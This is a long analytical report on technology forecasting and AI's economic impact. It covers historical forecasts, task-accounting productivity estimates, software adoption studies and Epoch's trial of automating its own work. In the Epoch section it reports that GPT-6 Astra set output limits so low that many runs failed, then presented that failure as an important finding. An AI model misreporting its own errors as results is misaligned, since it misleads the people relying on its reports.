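In 1937, twenty years before Popper's book, the sociologist William Ogburn estimated that most of the inventions that would influence American institutions over the next generation were "in existence now" (Godin 2010, *Innovation Without the Word*). That same year he directed the government report *Technological Trends and National Policy*.

Ogburn's reasoning started from the delay between invention and use. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper account of the report, gives the committee's figures for 19 inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913 and voted the most useful. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use. Commercial success took another 14 years and important use another 12, for a total of 50. Elsewhere Ogburn put the delay at about 25 years, and the delay to commercial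 production at 33. Any of these figures supports his conclusion. If an invention needs at least 25 years to matter, whatever matters in 1960 must already exist in 1935, so a planner can examine it then.

He was more interested in the social effects of inventions than in the inventions themselves. He looked for several inventions that pushed an institution in the same direction, because the push would continue even if one failed. He also knew that most inventions fail and that people find unexpected uses for the ones that succeed.

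The committee chose 13 inventions to study: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibers, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, the automobile trailer, gasoline from coal, steep-flight aircraft and "tray agriculture" (growing crops without soil).

The list holds up well. By 1960 nearly nine in ten American households had a television, and plastics, artificial fibers, synthetic rubber and air conditioning had all become large industries. Ogburn also asked whether the cotton picker would send the South's surplus labor to northern and western cities. About five million Black Southerners did move north and west between 1940 and 1970, although many went for factory jobs, or to escape segregation, before the machine had spread. Tray agriculture and gasoline made from coal had little impact. In a 1947 passage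 that Litwin Books reprinted as *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, Ogburn was still unsure whether anyone would want newspapers sent by facsimile, because a printed newspaper that came by mail or messenger was a cheap substitute.

The atomic bomb, the electronic computer, penicillin, radar and the jet engine all came into use within ten years, and none is among the 13. The committee missed two that already worked. British engineers had secretly demonstrated radar in 1935, and Frank Whittle first ran his jet engine in the spring of 1937. The other three did not yet exist in working form. Alexander Fleming had noticed penicillin in 1928, but nobody made a usable drug from it until the 1940s. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, and scientists in the United States were discussing its potential by January 1939, according to *The Academy in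 World War II*.

Much of the speed was due to the war. The Manhattan Institute describes how the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which the government set up in 1941, supported radar, early computers and the bomb project at the same time. The average delay of 50 years came from peacetime inventions that companies developed with their own money, so it was a poor guide to how much a government at war could do in five years.

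Ogburn relied on existing tools to forecast how American institutions would change over a generation, and for that purpose the word "most" holds up fairly well. Families in 1962 lived with cars, television, telephones and air conditioning, all of which existed in 1937. Antibiotics and nuclear weapons are real exceptions, and anyone who had used his list to predict how the Second World War would end would have been badly wrong. The computer eventually mattered more to the economy than any of the 13, but it had hardly begun to affect growth by 1962.

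### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Thirty years later, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research group, predicted specific inventions, which Popper had thought impossible in general. Their book *The Year 2000* (1967) lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each entry on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst). An entry counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay", the second-best grade, or better.

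In his review, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that about 45 percent of the forecasts passed. Andy Hines, a futurist, wondered why the score was so low and graded the list strictly himself. He found that 49 percent had clearly come about and another 25 percent had come close, but he decided not to count the near misses.

Whether 45 percent is a poor score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, and Muehlhauser argues that they meant it. They also printed a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities and offered even-money bets on those, "give or take a factor of five", which implies probabilities from 17 to 83 percent. The first hundred must each have had a chance above 83 percent to be more likely than everything on the second list. On this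 reading, Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. Muehlhauser adds that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so it is hard to know how obvious the successful forecasts were at the time.

Many of the failures were inventions that never came, such as human hibernation for months or years. Others were technologies that existed but that people didn't adopt. The panel gave one of its lowest ratings to nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, although the American government had already dug a large crater with one in 1962. A list like this can only reveal predictions that failed, because inventions that Kahn and Wiener never thought of aren't among the hundred and can't lower their score.

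About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in each of the eight other fields, which included health, materials, defense and aerospace. Albright attributes this difference to the sustained trends computing already had in 1967. Costs were falling and capabilities were rising year after year, and each improvement made the next one cheaper to develop.

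Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted "pervasive business use of computers", one of the four best-rated forecasts on the list. Yet the machines that made computers pervasive depended on the microprocessor, which nobody had built in 1967. Kahn and Wiener could predict what computers would do for businesses without knowing how engineers would make them cheap enough, because the trend in cost included the effect of inventions still to come as well as existing ones. This is the best evidence that a forecaster can get around Popper's argument, at least in a field with a steady trend.

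AI looks like such a field, but AI-assisted inventions mostly fall outside it, since drugs and materials are among the fields where at most half of the forecasts came true. A forecaster might reasonably trust a projection of what AI models will be able to do in 2032 and be much more doubtful of a list of the cures they will have found. AI might make progress in medicine steadier than it was in the twentieth century, but that is also a forecast and could be wrong.

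Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found the same overall accuracy in an older set of predictions by Americans. Less than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts in the relevant field did no better than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so neither is a safe default. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself, which is a reason to doubt both Ogburn's method and forecasts of AI's impact.

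### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. This figure, which became one of the most famous in the debate about AI and work, was based on the machine learning of their day. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged, for each of 70 occupations, whether computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data. A statistical model then extended these judgments to 702 occupations, using measures of how much each one depended on three "bottlenecks", or things that machines did badly: handling objects in cluttered places, creative intelligence and social intelligence.

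The method treats the bottlenecks as fixed, so it cannot predict when a new way of building AI might remove one and expose the jobs that depended on it. This is roughly what happened to creative work. Within ten years of the paper, language and image models could write advertising copy and draw illustrations, while many of the routine jobs that Frey and Osborne had rated as highly exposed still employed people.

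Frey and Osborne returned to the subject in 2023 with *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. In it they recall the technology that had impressed people before their first paper, such as IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, they now thought that remote jobs were more exposed and that AI would make in-person social skills more valuable, which narrows the old social bottleneck to face-to-face work. They still considered creative jobs less prone to automation, but expected easier content creation to bring more competition and lower wages. They also expected AI to keep making things up, so firms would mostly keep a person in the loop.

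Frey told Fortune (2023) that generative AI was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". He and Osborne reasoned that AI does best when people know what they want to optimize, such as the score in a video game, and that it isn't clear what to optimize to get something entirely new. Three years later OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which looks more like a breakthrough than a sequel. This result counts against the forecast more than the reasoning behind it, since a computer can check a proof much as it can count points in a game. Frey and Osborne wrongly assumed that something entirely new couldn't also be checkable. There is still no such check for a novel or a new kind of business.

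So they relied on existing tools twice, ten years apart. The second time, they did say that bigger effects would come from elsewhere, at least in the title of a short article, *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (2023). The title may well prove right about the models available that October. Companies have since replaced those models several times, mostly by extending the same methods, so the title could be wrong if only new methods count as new technologies, but correct if new models also count.

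### Stanford's 2016 forecast for 2030

The first report of Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* is the closest precedent for a forecast of AI in the 2030s. A panel of experts considered what AI would do in a typical North American city by 2030. *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030*, a summary written in November 2016, calls the date "close enough in to be imaginable". The panel covered eight areas of life and expected physical help for the elderly, drones and self-driving trucks delivering online purchases, and robots climbing the stairs to a customer's front door. It also thought AI and robotics would spread in industries that struggle to attract young workers, such as farming and food processing.

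These expectations followed from the methods that had succeeded in the previous four years. Deep neural networks had become very good at recognizing images and speech, and a machine that can see seems most useful if it can also move about. The panel noted that speech recognition and text processing were becoming ordinary products for widely spoken languages, and that researchers were turning to systems that could hold a conversation. The panel was right about the direction, but treated language as one kind of perception among several. Nothing in the report suggests that a program trained to predict text would write software and do mathematics within ten years.

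The panel relied on existing tools, which have progressed more slowly than it hoped. Driverless taxis operate in a number of cities, but few robots carry deliveries up front steps. The forecast has four years left to run and could still turn out right about trucks and drones, but it would have missed the most important AI of its period.

### How much of 2026's AI existed in 2016

The table lists the six main ingredients of today's AI and the date each first worked. These dates make the panel's omission look more excusable. In training from human feedback, one of the six, people compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers then train the model to produce outputs that the second network rates highly. Reinforcement learning, another of the six, is training by reward, the approach behind OpenAI's o1.

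| Ingredient | What existed in December 2016 | First working form | In time for a 2016 forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Deep networks that recognized images and speech | 1958 | Yes |
| Graphics chips for training | Standard equipment in AI laboratories | About 2009 | Yes |
| Transformer | Attention, its central mechanism, in translation programs | 2017 | No |
| Large-scale pretraining on text | Small experiments | 2018 | No |
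| Training from human feedback | Simple programs that learned from a person's ratings | 2017 | No |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning in games, such as Go | 2024 | No |

In 2016, four of the six did not exist in working form, though each had a predecessor that did. If Buxton's rule were applied generously, all six would count as existing by then.

Counting ingredients doesn't measure how much each one matters. The test from the start of this report is more informative: could a competent team with the methods of December 2016 and unlimited money have built the AI of 2026? The team would probably have trained an enormous recurrent network, the usual design for text at the time. These networks process a passage one word after another, so engineers can't easily split the training among thousands of chips. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that recurrent networks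 did about as well as transformers on the first words of a passage but made much less use of earlier text in a long one. An agent needs that earlier text to keep track of a whole software project. The team's system would have been useful but well short of a 2026 agent. Nobody knows how far short, because nobody has spent a modern training budget on a 2016 design.

The answer also depends heavily on the date of the forecast, and changed from "mostly not yet invented" in 2016 to "mostly invented" in 2018. By the end of 2018, laboratories had working versions of the transformer, large-scale pretraining and training from human feedback. A forecaster asking that December which technologies would dominate AI in 2026 would have had five of the six ingredients available, although few people would have picked them out. Lecture notes titled *Is specific technological progress predictable?* make the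 related point that people often don't recognize the most important inventions as inventions at first. A forecaster in December 2026 can't be sure whether their position is more like that of 2016 or 2018. The last years of the 2030s are also further from 2026 than 2026 was from either of those years, which leaves more time for something new.

### What 2016's AI still earns

Other kinds of AI also mattered between 2016 and 2026, though language models get most of the attention. Neural networks were already choosing YouTube's recommendations in 2016, and programs that predict which ad a person will click on were in use even earlier. According to their annual reports, Google took in about $265 billion from advertising in 2024 and Meta about $161 billion.

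Only part of that money is due to AI, since companies sold advertisements long before they could predict clicks. If a fifth of it is, which is a guess, the older kind of AI earned the two companies about $85 billion in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic together took in well under $10 billion. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached an annualized $100 billion. Revenue from language models would therefore have roughly matched revenue from the older AI only in the last year of the decade.

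A forecaster in 2016 should have said that new methods would supply at least half of AI's revenue in 2026, with their share rising fast, but that existing methods would supply most of the revenue over the ten years combined. This comparison leaves out much of the older AI, including speech recognition and machine translation, and much of the newer, including Google's and Microsoft's language models. The advertising programs have also changed and now contain transformers themselves. Revenue is also a poor measure of impact, because one firm's advertising often just takes customers from another, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without paying.

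Even so, the decade from 2016 to 2026 is weaker evidence for new methods than it first appears. In the previous section's estimate from history, it counted as a clear failure for the view that existing methods supply most of the impact. Counting it as half a failure would raise the estimate on the strict reading from 67 percent to 75 percent. A forecaster who cares mainly about the end of the 2030s should still count it as a clear failure.

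### Recent forecasts of AI

Frey, Osborne and the Stanford panel all forecast ten years or more ahead. Over shorter periods, forecasters' most common recent mistake by far has been underestimating AI progress, as Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

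| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
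| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open math problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median answer from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers. Todd was hardly closer, and gave it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Like Frey, he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

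He gives two main reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to expect low scores to keep rising by the same number of points, when steady progress would keep doubling them. If a score had gone from 2 to 4 percent in some period, he would expect it to go from 10 to 12 percent in a similar period later on, rather than from 10 to 20. The forecasters had a sustained trend of the kind Albright described, in the field where such trends had worked best, and most of them bet on it slowing down.

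In March 2025, Todd named four sources of progress that were already in use: pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think, and better agent software. All four have kept working, so the forecasters mostly underestimated successor systems. On the loose reading, this is a reason to expect more from technologies that don't exist yet, but on the strict reading it is a reason to expect less, because methods that developers already had turned out to be worth more than almost anyone thought. Eighteen months is also too short to test whether people underestimate new methods.

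AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite result. By September 2026, it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed. It covers the loudest public claims, which are more likely to be extreme, and counts a claim that comes true a year late as a miss. But several of its misses concern work, whereas Todd's mostly concern test scores. One is the claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Another is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years or so. Hinton, like the Stanford panel, was relying on the image recognition of that year, and hospitals still employ radiologists.

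Wise's finding about 1890 to 1940, that effects were harder to predict than the technology, fits this pattern. Todd, however, predicted the effects better than the technology because he expected them to be small. He wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue as normal for a while, and by October 2026 he had found no large effect on output or employment.

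## Estimating what today's AI would do if progress stopped

AI's effect on the economy could still grow a good deal without better models, as firms adopt today's, and several economists have tried to estimate how much. Most use the same short calculation, which Haskel and Corrado call task accounting. It adds up how much cheaper AI would make the work people already do.

### The calculation

Task accounting multiplies four numbers:

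*productivity gain = share of work AI can help with × share of that work where using AI pays × saving in labor cost × labor's share of costs*

The main estimate in *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) is that AI would add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth if its savings took ten years to arrive. For an economy that spends $100 a year on production, the estimate assumes that AI can help with tasks that cost $60, and that it saves more than it costs on half of those, or $30. Labor makes up 57 percent of the $30, or $17.10, and AI cuts that by 40 percent, which saves $6.84. The economy can then produce the same things for about 7 percent less.

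Economists justify the multiplication with Hulten's theorem, which states that a small saving on one activity raises the economy's productivity by the saving times the activity's share of the economy. For example, a 10 percent saving on an activity that makes up 5 percent of output raises productivity by half a percent. The theorem is exact only for small savings, which is a problem when applying it to AI, because some of the savings people report are enormous.

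The gain happens once. When every firm that can profit from the technology has adopted it, growth returns to its old rate in an economy about 7 percent richer. The annual figure therefore depends on how long adoption takes. Over twenty years, the same gain would add only 0.34 percentage points a year to growth.

Aghion and Bunel leave out any help that AI gives to research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of a similar estimate, calls this kind of omission the biggest problem with the approach, since faster research could matter more than cheaper office work. This is a fair criticism of an estimate of everything AI will do. But the omission helps when estimating what today's AI would do if progress stopped, because inventions made with AI's help should be counted separately anyway.

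### Why the published figures differ so much

Haskel and Corrado report that estimates of what AI will add to annual labor productivity growth over a decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points. The OECD working paper *Miracle or Myth?* estimates 0.4 to 0.9 points. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) attribute the differences to the choice of model and inputs.

The estimates differ partly because some measure labor productivity and others measure total factor productivity. Labor productivity rises by more, because firms with better technology also buy more equipment for each worker. Dividing growth in total factor productivity by labor's share of costs gives roughly the growth in labor productivity. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of 0.07 points a year for total factor productivity becomes 0.12 points for labor productivity.

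Acemoglu's estimate is the best-known low one. At the high end, Anthropic calculated in November 2025 that the models of the time could raise annual American labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points, equivalent to about 1.1 points of total factor productivity growth. The table compares both estimates with Aghion and Bunel's.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
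| Share of work AI can help with | 19.9% | 60% | About 11% |
| Share of that work where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of all work affected | 4.6% | 30% | About 11% |
| Saving on each task | 27% | 40% | About 80% |
| Labor's share | 57% | 57% | 64% |
| Total factor productivity, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.1 |

Acemoglu uses the same formula as Aghion and Bunel, but their results differ almost tenfold. Aghion and Bunel assume that AI can help with 60 percent of work, three times Acemoglu's figure, because they rely on a study that compared AI with the abilities a job requires, while he relies on one that went through jobs task by task. A job can require abilities that AI has and still consist largely of tasks it can't do, so 60 percent was probably too high for the AI of 2024.

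The next input comes from a study of computer vision, which found that at current costs it would be profitable for American firms to use AI for only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu uses that figure. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing gets 22 percent cheaper every year, which raises the share to about 50 percent within ten years. Their estimate therefore assumes that AI models stop improving but computing keeps getting cheaper. If they used 23 percent instead, their estimate would fall from 0.68 points to 0.31.

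Even the saving per task depends on when researchers measure it. Acemoglu averages a 40 percent gain from a trial of professional writing with a 14 percent gain in customer service, which gives 27 percent. The customer service figure covers the first month after the firm introduced the tool, and the gain later rose to about 25 percent. Aghion and Bunel use the later figure, add a trial in which programmers gained 56 percent, and get an average of 40 percent.

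Anthropic estimated the savings from 100,000 conversations with Claude instead of from trials. Its researchers had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the person with AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent. The researchers matched the conversations to a government list of the tasks in each occupation, weighted each task by the wages paid for it, and assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. They also assumed that everyone would use AI for the tasks that did appear within ten years. The 11 percent in the table is calculated from Anthropic's total and the typical time saved, and is not Anthropic's own figure.

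A model's guess about its own usefulness is weak evidence. On 1,000 software tasks, Claude's time estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, slightly below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. A larger problem is that a conversation doesn't show the time someone spends afterward checking and fixing the result. Randomized trials, which include some of that time, have mostly found savings of 14 to 56 percent, but in one trial people took longer with AI.

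Two months later, Anthropic's economists made some of these corrections in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026). They multiplied each time saving by Claude's success rate at the task, which lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 for people using the chatbot and 1.0 for companies calling the model from their own programs. They then allowed for tasks that depend on one another, because a teacher who plans lessons faster still has to stand in front of the class. With both corrections, the estimate was 0.6 to 0.8 points.

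Round numbers help illustrate the second correction. If AI does 11 percent of the work five times as fast, it frees about 9 percent of everyone's hours. That raises output per hour by about 10 percent, or a little under 1 point a year. The original estimate of 1.8 points assumes that people keep spending the same hours on those tasks, produce five times as much, and find the extra output worth having. A lawyer might welcome five times as many research memos, but five times as many invoices would probably not be useful.

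Appel and colleagues also counted only tasks that came up at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including tasks that came up at least 15 times raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. One company using one kind of data can therefore produce estimates from 0.6 to 5 points, so a forecaster shouldn't treat any single published figure as a measurement.

### The case that existing systems are enough

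All of these estimates describe models that newer ones have since surpassed. Mollick (2026) argues in *The Overhang* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could already transform large parts of the economy. He thinks people barely use what the models can do, and calls this gap a capability overhang.

Mollick, for instance, asked Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's library in three dimensions. The model couldn't find a floor plan, so it worked from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogs. It placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 spaces on the shelves and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown. Mollick thinks the job would have taken researchers, programmers and designers weeks. He also didn't know that GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a difficult 3D modeling program, until it did so while making a trailer for his book. Mollick writes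 about AI for a living, so most offices probably know even less about what these models can do.

Still, nobody would have paid a team to spend weeks rebuilding Eco's library. When people do work only because AI makes it nearly free, the wages it would once have cost overstate its value. Anthropic's estimate has the same weakness. Mollick also chose the projects himself and knew enough to spot the models' mistakes.

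In 2025, Trenton Bricken claimed that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even with no further progress. His claim relies on companies training models for each task rather than on users like Mollick, and he argued that it should hold even for someone who thinks the models have no general intelligence. He and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would operate a computer reliably enough to do a person's taxes. Patel gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes by 2028, with impressive demonstrations before then. GPT-6 Astra's operation of a video generator through Mollick's browser is consistent with both forecasts, because mistakes in a film trailer, unlike mistakes in a tax return, don't lead to fines.

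### Patel's objection and the answers to it

Patel was replying to people who say that today's AI systems would change the economy far more than the internet did, even if progress stopped. He had used language models for tasks that should have suited them perfectly, such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips to post, and he rated them five out of ten. The models improved within a session but didn't retain the improvement. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay himself, the model made good suggestions for the next paragraph, but it could no longer do so in the following session.

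Patel's ceiling of 25 percent of white-collar employment is less pessimistic than it sounds. If white-collar jobs receive half of all pay, a quarter of them would account for 12.5 percent of pay, slightly more than the share of work behind Anthropic's estimate. If everyone who lost such a job found equally productive work elsewhere, output could rise by about 14 percent. Patel may have expected much less than his ceiling. But he and Bricken were also measuring different things, since AI can automate many of the tasks in a job without eliminating the job.

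Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answers in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel gave up too soon. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach the model Patel's style, he can save good examples and supply them at the start of every session. Programmers can write the reason for a decision into the code, where it will be available to the model next time. Mowshowitz also points out that many employees don't earn back their cost for years, and that a doctor trains for a decade. Few firms have spent anything comparable on fitting a model to one job, because a better model will soon replace it. One commenter he quotes asks whether AI has to work like a human employee, or whether firms could find another workflow that makes good use of the labor it provides.

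Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, agrees with Patel that mass automation of white-collar work needs further progress. But he thinks a little extra training would probably have fixed Patel's podcast problem, and that models failed at most useful work for other reasons, such as being poor agents or getting confused. Those weaknesses are less severe in newer models.

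Saved examples, notes and better instructions don't change the model, so their benefits count as those of existing systems, while extra training produces a successor system. Much of what Bricken, Greenblatt and Mowshowitz describe is extra training, so their accounts support the view that AI needs no new inventions more than the view that the products of 2026 are enough.

### What surveys of use show

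Many people use AI at work, but few use it for much of their work. In 2025, 40 percent of American employees used it at work, twice the share of two years earlier, according to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). Yet Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7 percent at the end of that year. On Aghion and Bunel's inputs, using AI should eventually be profitable for 30 percent of work, so people were using it for about a fifth of that. Both surveys are about a year old and the numbers have probably risen, but the gap was large enough to support Mollick's claim.

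Slow diffusion explains some of the gap. Models need background information for complicated work, and many firms keep theirs in old databases or in employees' heads. Getting it out can require costly new data systems. But Claude's use was evening out quickly across American states in late 2025. In a January report, Appel and colleagues expected use per person to be equal within two to five years, compared with about fifty for earlier technologies. They based this on a change over three months and could not rule out a much slower pace.

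AI use is also concentrated in software. In November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, made up a third of conversations with Claude and almost half of the traffic from companies' own programs. Software is therefore the best place to see what happens once a profession has adopted AI widely.

### What happened in software

Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026) summarizes, in Chinese, a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang of about 100,000 developers who used AI tools between 2022 and 2026. Tools that complete a line of code raised developers' activity by about 40 percent. The gain was 140 percent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 percent with agents that work alone.

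The gain from agents shrank at every step toward a finished product. Developers working with agents produced 741 percent more lines of code and 65 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), but only 20 percent more releases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), a later account, reports a 30 percent rise in releases. New apps appeared faster in the main app stores from mid-2025, but people did not spend more time on new apps in total, so many of the extra ones had almost no users.

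Demirer and co-authors summarize this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. The elasticity measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, and 0.25 is very low. Suppose writing code counts as much toward a release as all the later steps combined, such as reviewing, testing and distributing. At that elasticity, 140 percent more code would yield about 23 percent more releases, close to what the economists observed. Unlimited code would yield only 26 percent more. At an elasticity of 1, which Anthropic assumed in its first estimate, 140 percent more code would yield 55 percent more releases.

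Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for the bottleneck in records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later. After firms adopted agents, more code arrived for review and more of it had problems. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

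This supports Patel's side, since a better model would make fewer mistakes and could do more of the reviewing. But a firm could clear some of the queue without a better model, by writing more automatic tests or reviewing low-risk changes less thoroughly. Developers had used capable agents for only a year or two when these studies ended, and at that stage of electrification most factories still ran their machines from the old line shaft.

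### A research group tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested leading models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them as it would grade its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and that staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

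Some failures came from poor judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's charts and still drew a cluttered one. That counts against Mowshowitz's hope that good examples can replace learning on the job, although it is only one chart. Fable 5.1 could usually make a basic chart on the first try, and Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

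*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models in November, including newer versions from both companies, and that again none met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, one update closed about half of Fable's gap in a few weeks, so a forecaster who assumed progress stopped in October would be estimating the effects of a noticeably worse worker than one who assumed it stopped in December.

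Epoch measured whether AI could do the work alone, but task accounting depends on how much time AI saves. If a designer needs four hours to make a chart, but only two to fix the model's attempt, the model has failed Epoch's test and still saved half the time. The trial is strong evidence that existing systems can't yet do whole jobs alone, but much weaker evidence against a large gain in productivity. It also doesn't settle Bricken's claim, which was about tasks and assumed that companies would first collect data on each one.

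### What firms could still change

Task accounting measures how much faster people do their present tasks and assumes the work is organized the same way. In the 1890s, it would have counted the fuel savings from factory electricity, which were at most 3 percent of costs, and missed the gains of 20 or 30 percent from rearranging the factory. Anthropic's researchers concede that the largest gains from earlier technologies came from reorganization, which their method can't predict.

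The way people use a model already makes a large difference to how long a task it can complete. In November 2025, when companies' programs sent Claude a task and took the first answer, it succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. Appel and colleagues estimate that when people talked with Claude and corrected it along the way, it had the same success rate on tasks that would take 19 hours. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, and the 19 hours is an extrapolation. But the difference suggests that a firm can get much longer work out of an unchanged model by breaking the work into steps and checking each one.

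Anthropic is probably the most thoroughly reorganized firm so far. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Output per person had risen in sales and contracts as well as code, and the same employees produced more after they took up new tools. Human attention was the limit, because employees outside technical jobs would have needed half their week just to read what their agents wrote. People began building tools to monitor the agents instead. Other firms should expect smaller gains, since Anthropic sells the product and employs people who are unusually good at using it. Its models also kept improving during the study, so the gains are not all due to reorganization.

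### What a freeze would do to investment

Firms would have more reason to reorganize if they knew AI had stopped improving. Suppose a firm can spend $1 million rebuilding a department around a 2026 model and save $400,000 a year. If a better model makes the new arrangement obsolete after two years, the firm loses $200,000. If the model stays the best available for ten years, the firm gains $3 million.

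If progress stopped, AI companies could use the chips that now train new models to run existing ones, and competition between similar products would push prices down. But investors have financed these companies partly because they expect better models. Some companies might fail, and the survivors might have to raise prices to pay for data centers they had already ordered. These changes would be slow unless people believed that progress had stopped, and even after a year without any, many managers would assume that the next model was late.

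### An estimate for the models of late 2026

Three of the four inputs from 2024 need updating. The fourth, labor's share of costs, doesn't depend on the AI model. The figures here are judgments that allow for cheaper chips and better agent software but no new training.

AI agents can now operate ordinary software, so the estimate that AI can help with 60 percent of work is more believable than it was in 2024. The estimate shouldn't be much higher. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI at intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that most jobs also involve a good deal of other work.

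It seems reasonable to estimate that using AI is worthwhile for 60 percent of that work, up from 50, because a model that can finish longer tasks is worth more effort to set up. Price still keeps this estimate down. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) finds that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks, though a cheaper model may do some of them well enough.

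The saving per task should also rise, since the longest time horizon METR reports for public models is now 27 hours and models presumably fail at shorter tasks less often than before. A saving of 60 percent is between the trials' results and Anthropic's figure of 80 percent.

These inputs give 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.57, or a productivity gain of about 12 percent by 2036. Bottlenecks roughly halved Anthropic's estimate, and would reduce this one to about 6 percent. After firms invest in more equipment to match, output would rise by roughly 10 to 19 percent. The bottlenecks in software look tighter than Anthropic assumed, which makes the lower end more likely, but a reorganization like the one in electric factories would push the gain toward the upper end or past it. Anything from 4 percent, the bottom of the OECD paper's range, to 30 percent is plausible.

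Aghion and Bunel calculate that if AI matched the effect of electricity in 1920s Europe, it would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 14 percent over a decade. That is close to the middle of the 10 to 19 percent range, so there is about an even chance that existing systems would have a transformative effect on output without further progress.

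## Estimating how much future AI systems and methods will add

The models of the early 2030s will be able to do much more than those of 2026. Forecasters have to estimate how much more, and how much of the gain depends on new AI methods. They usually start with METR's time horizons.

### How fast AI is improving

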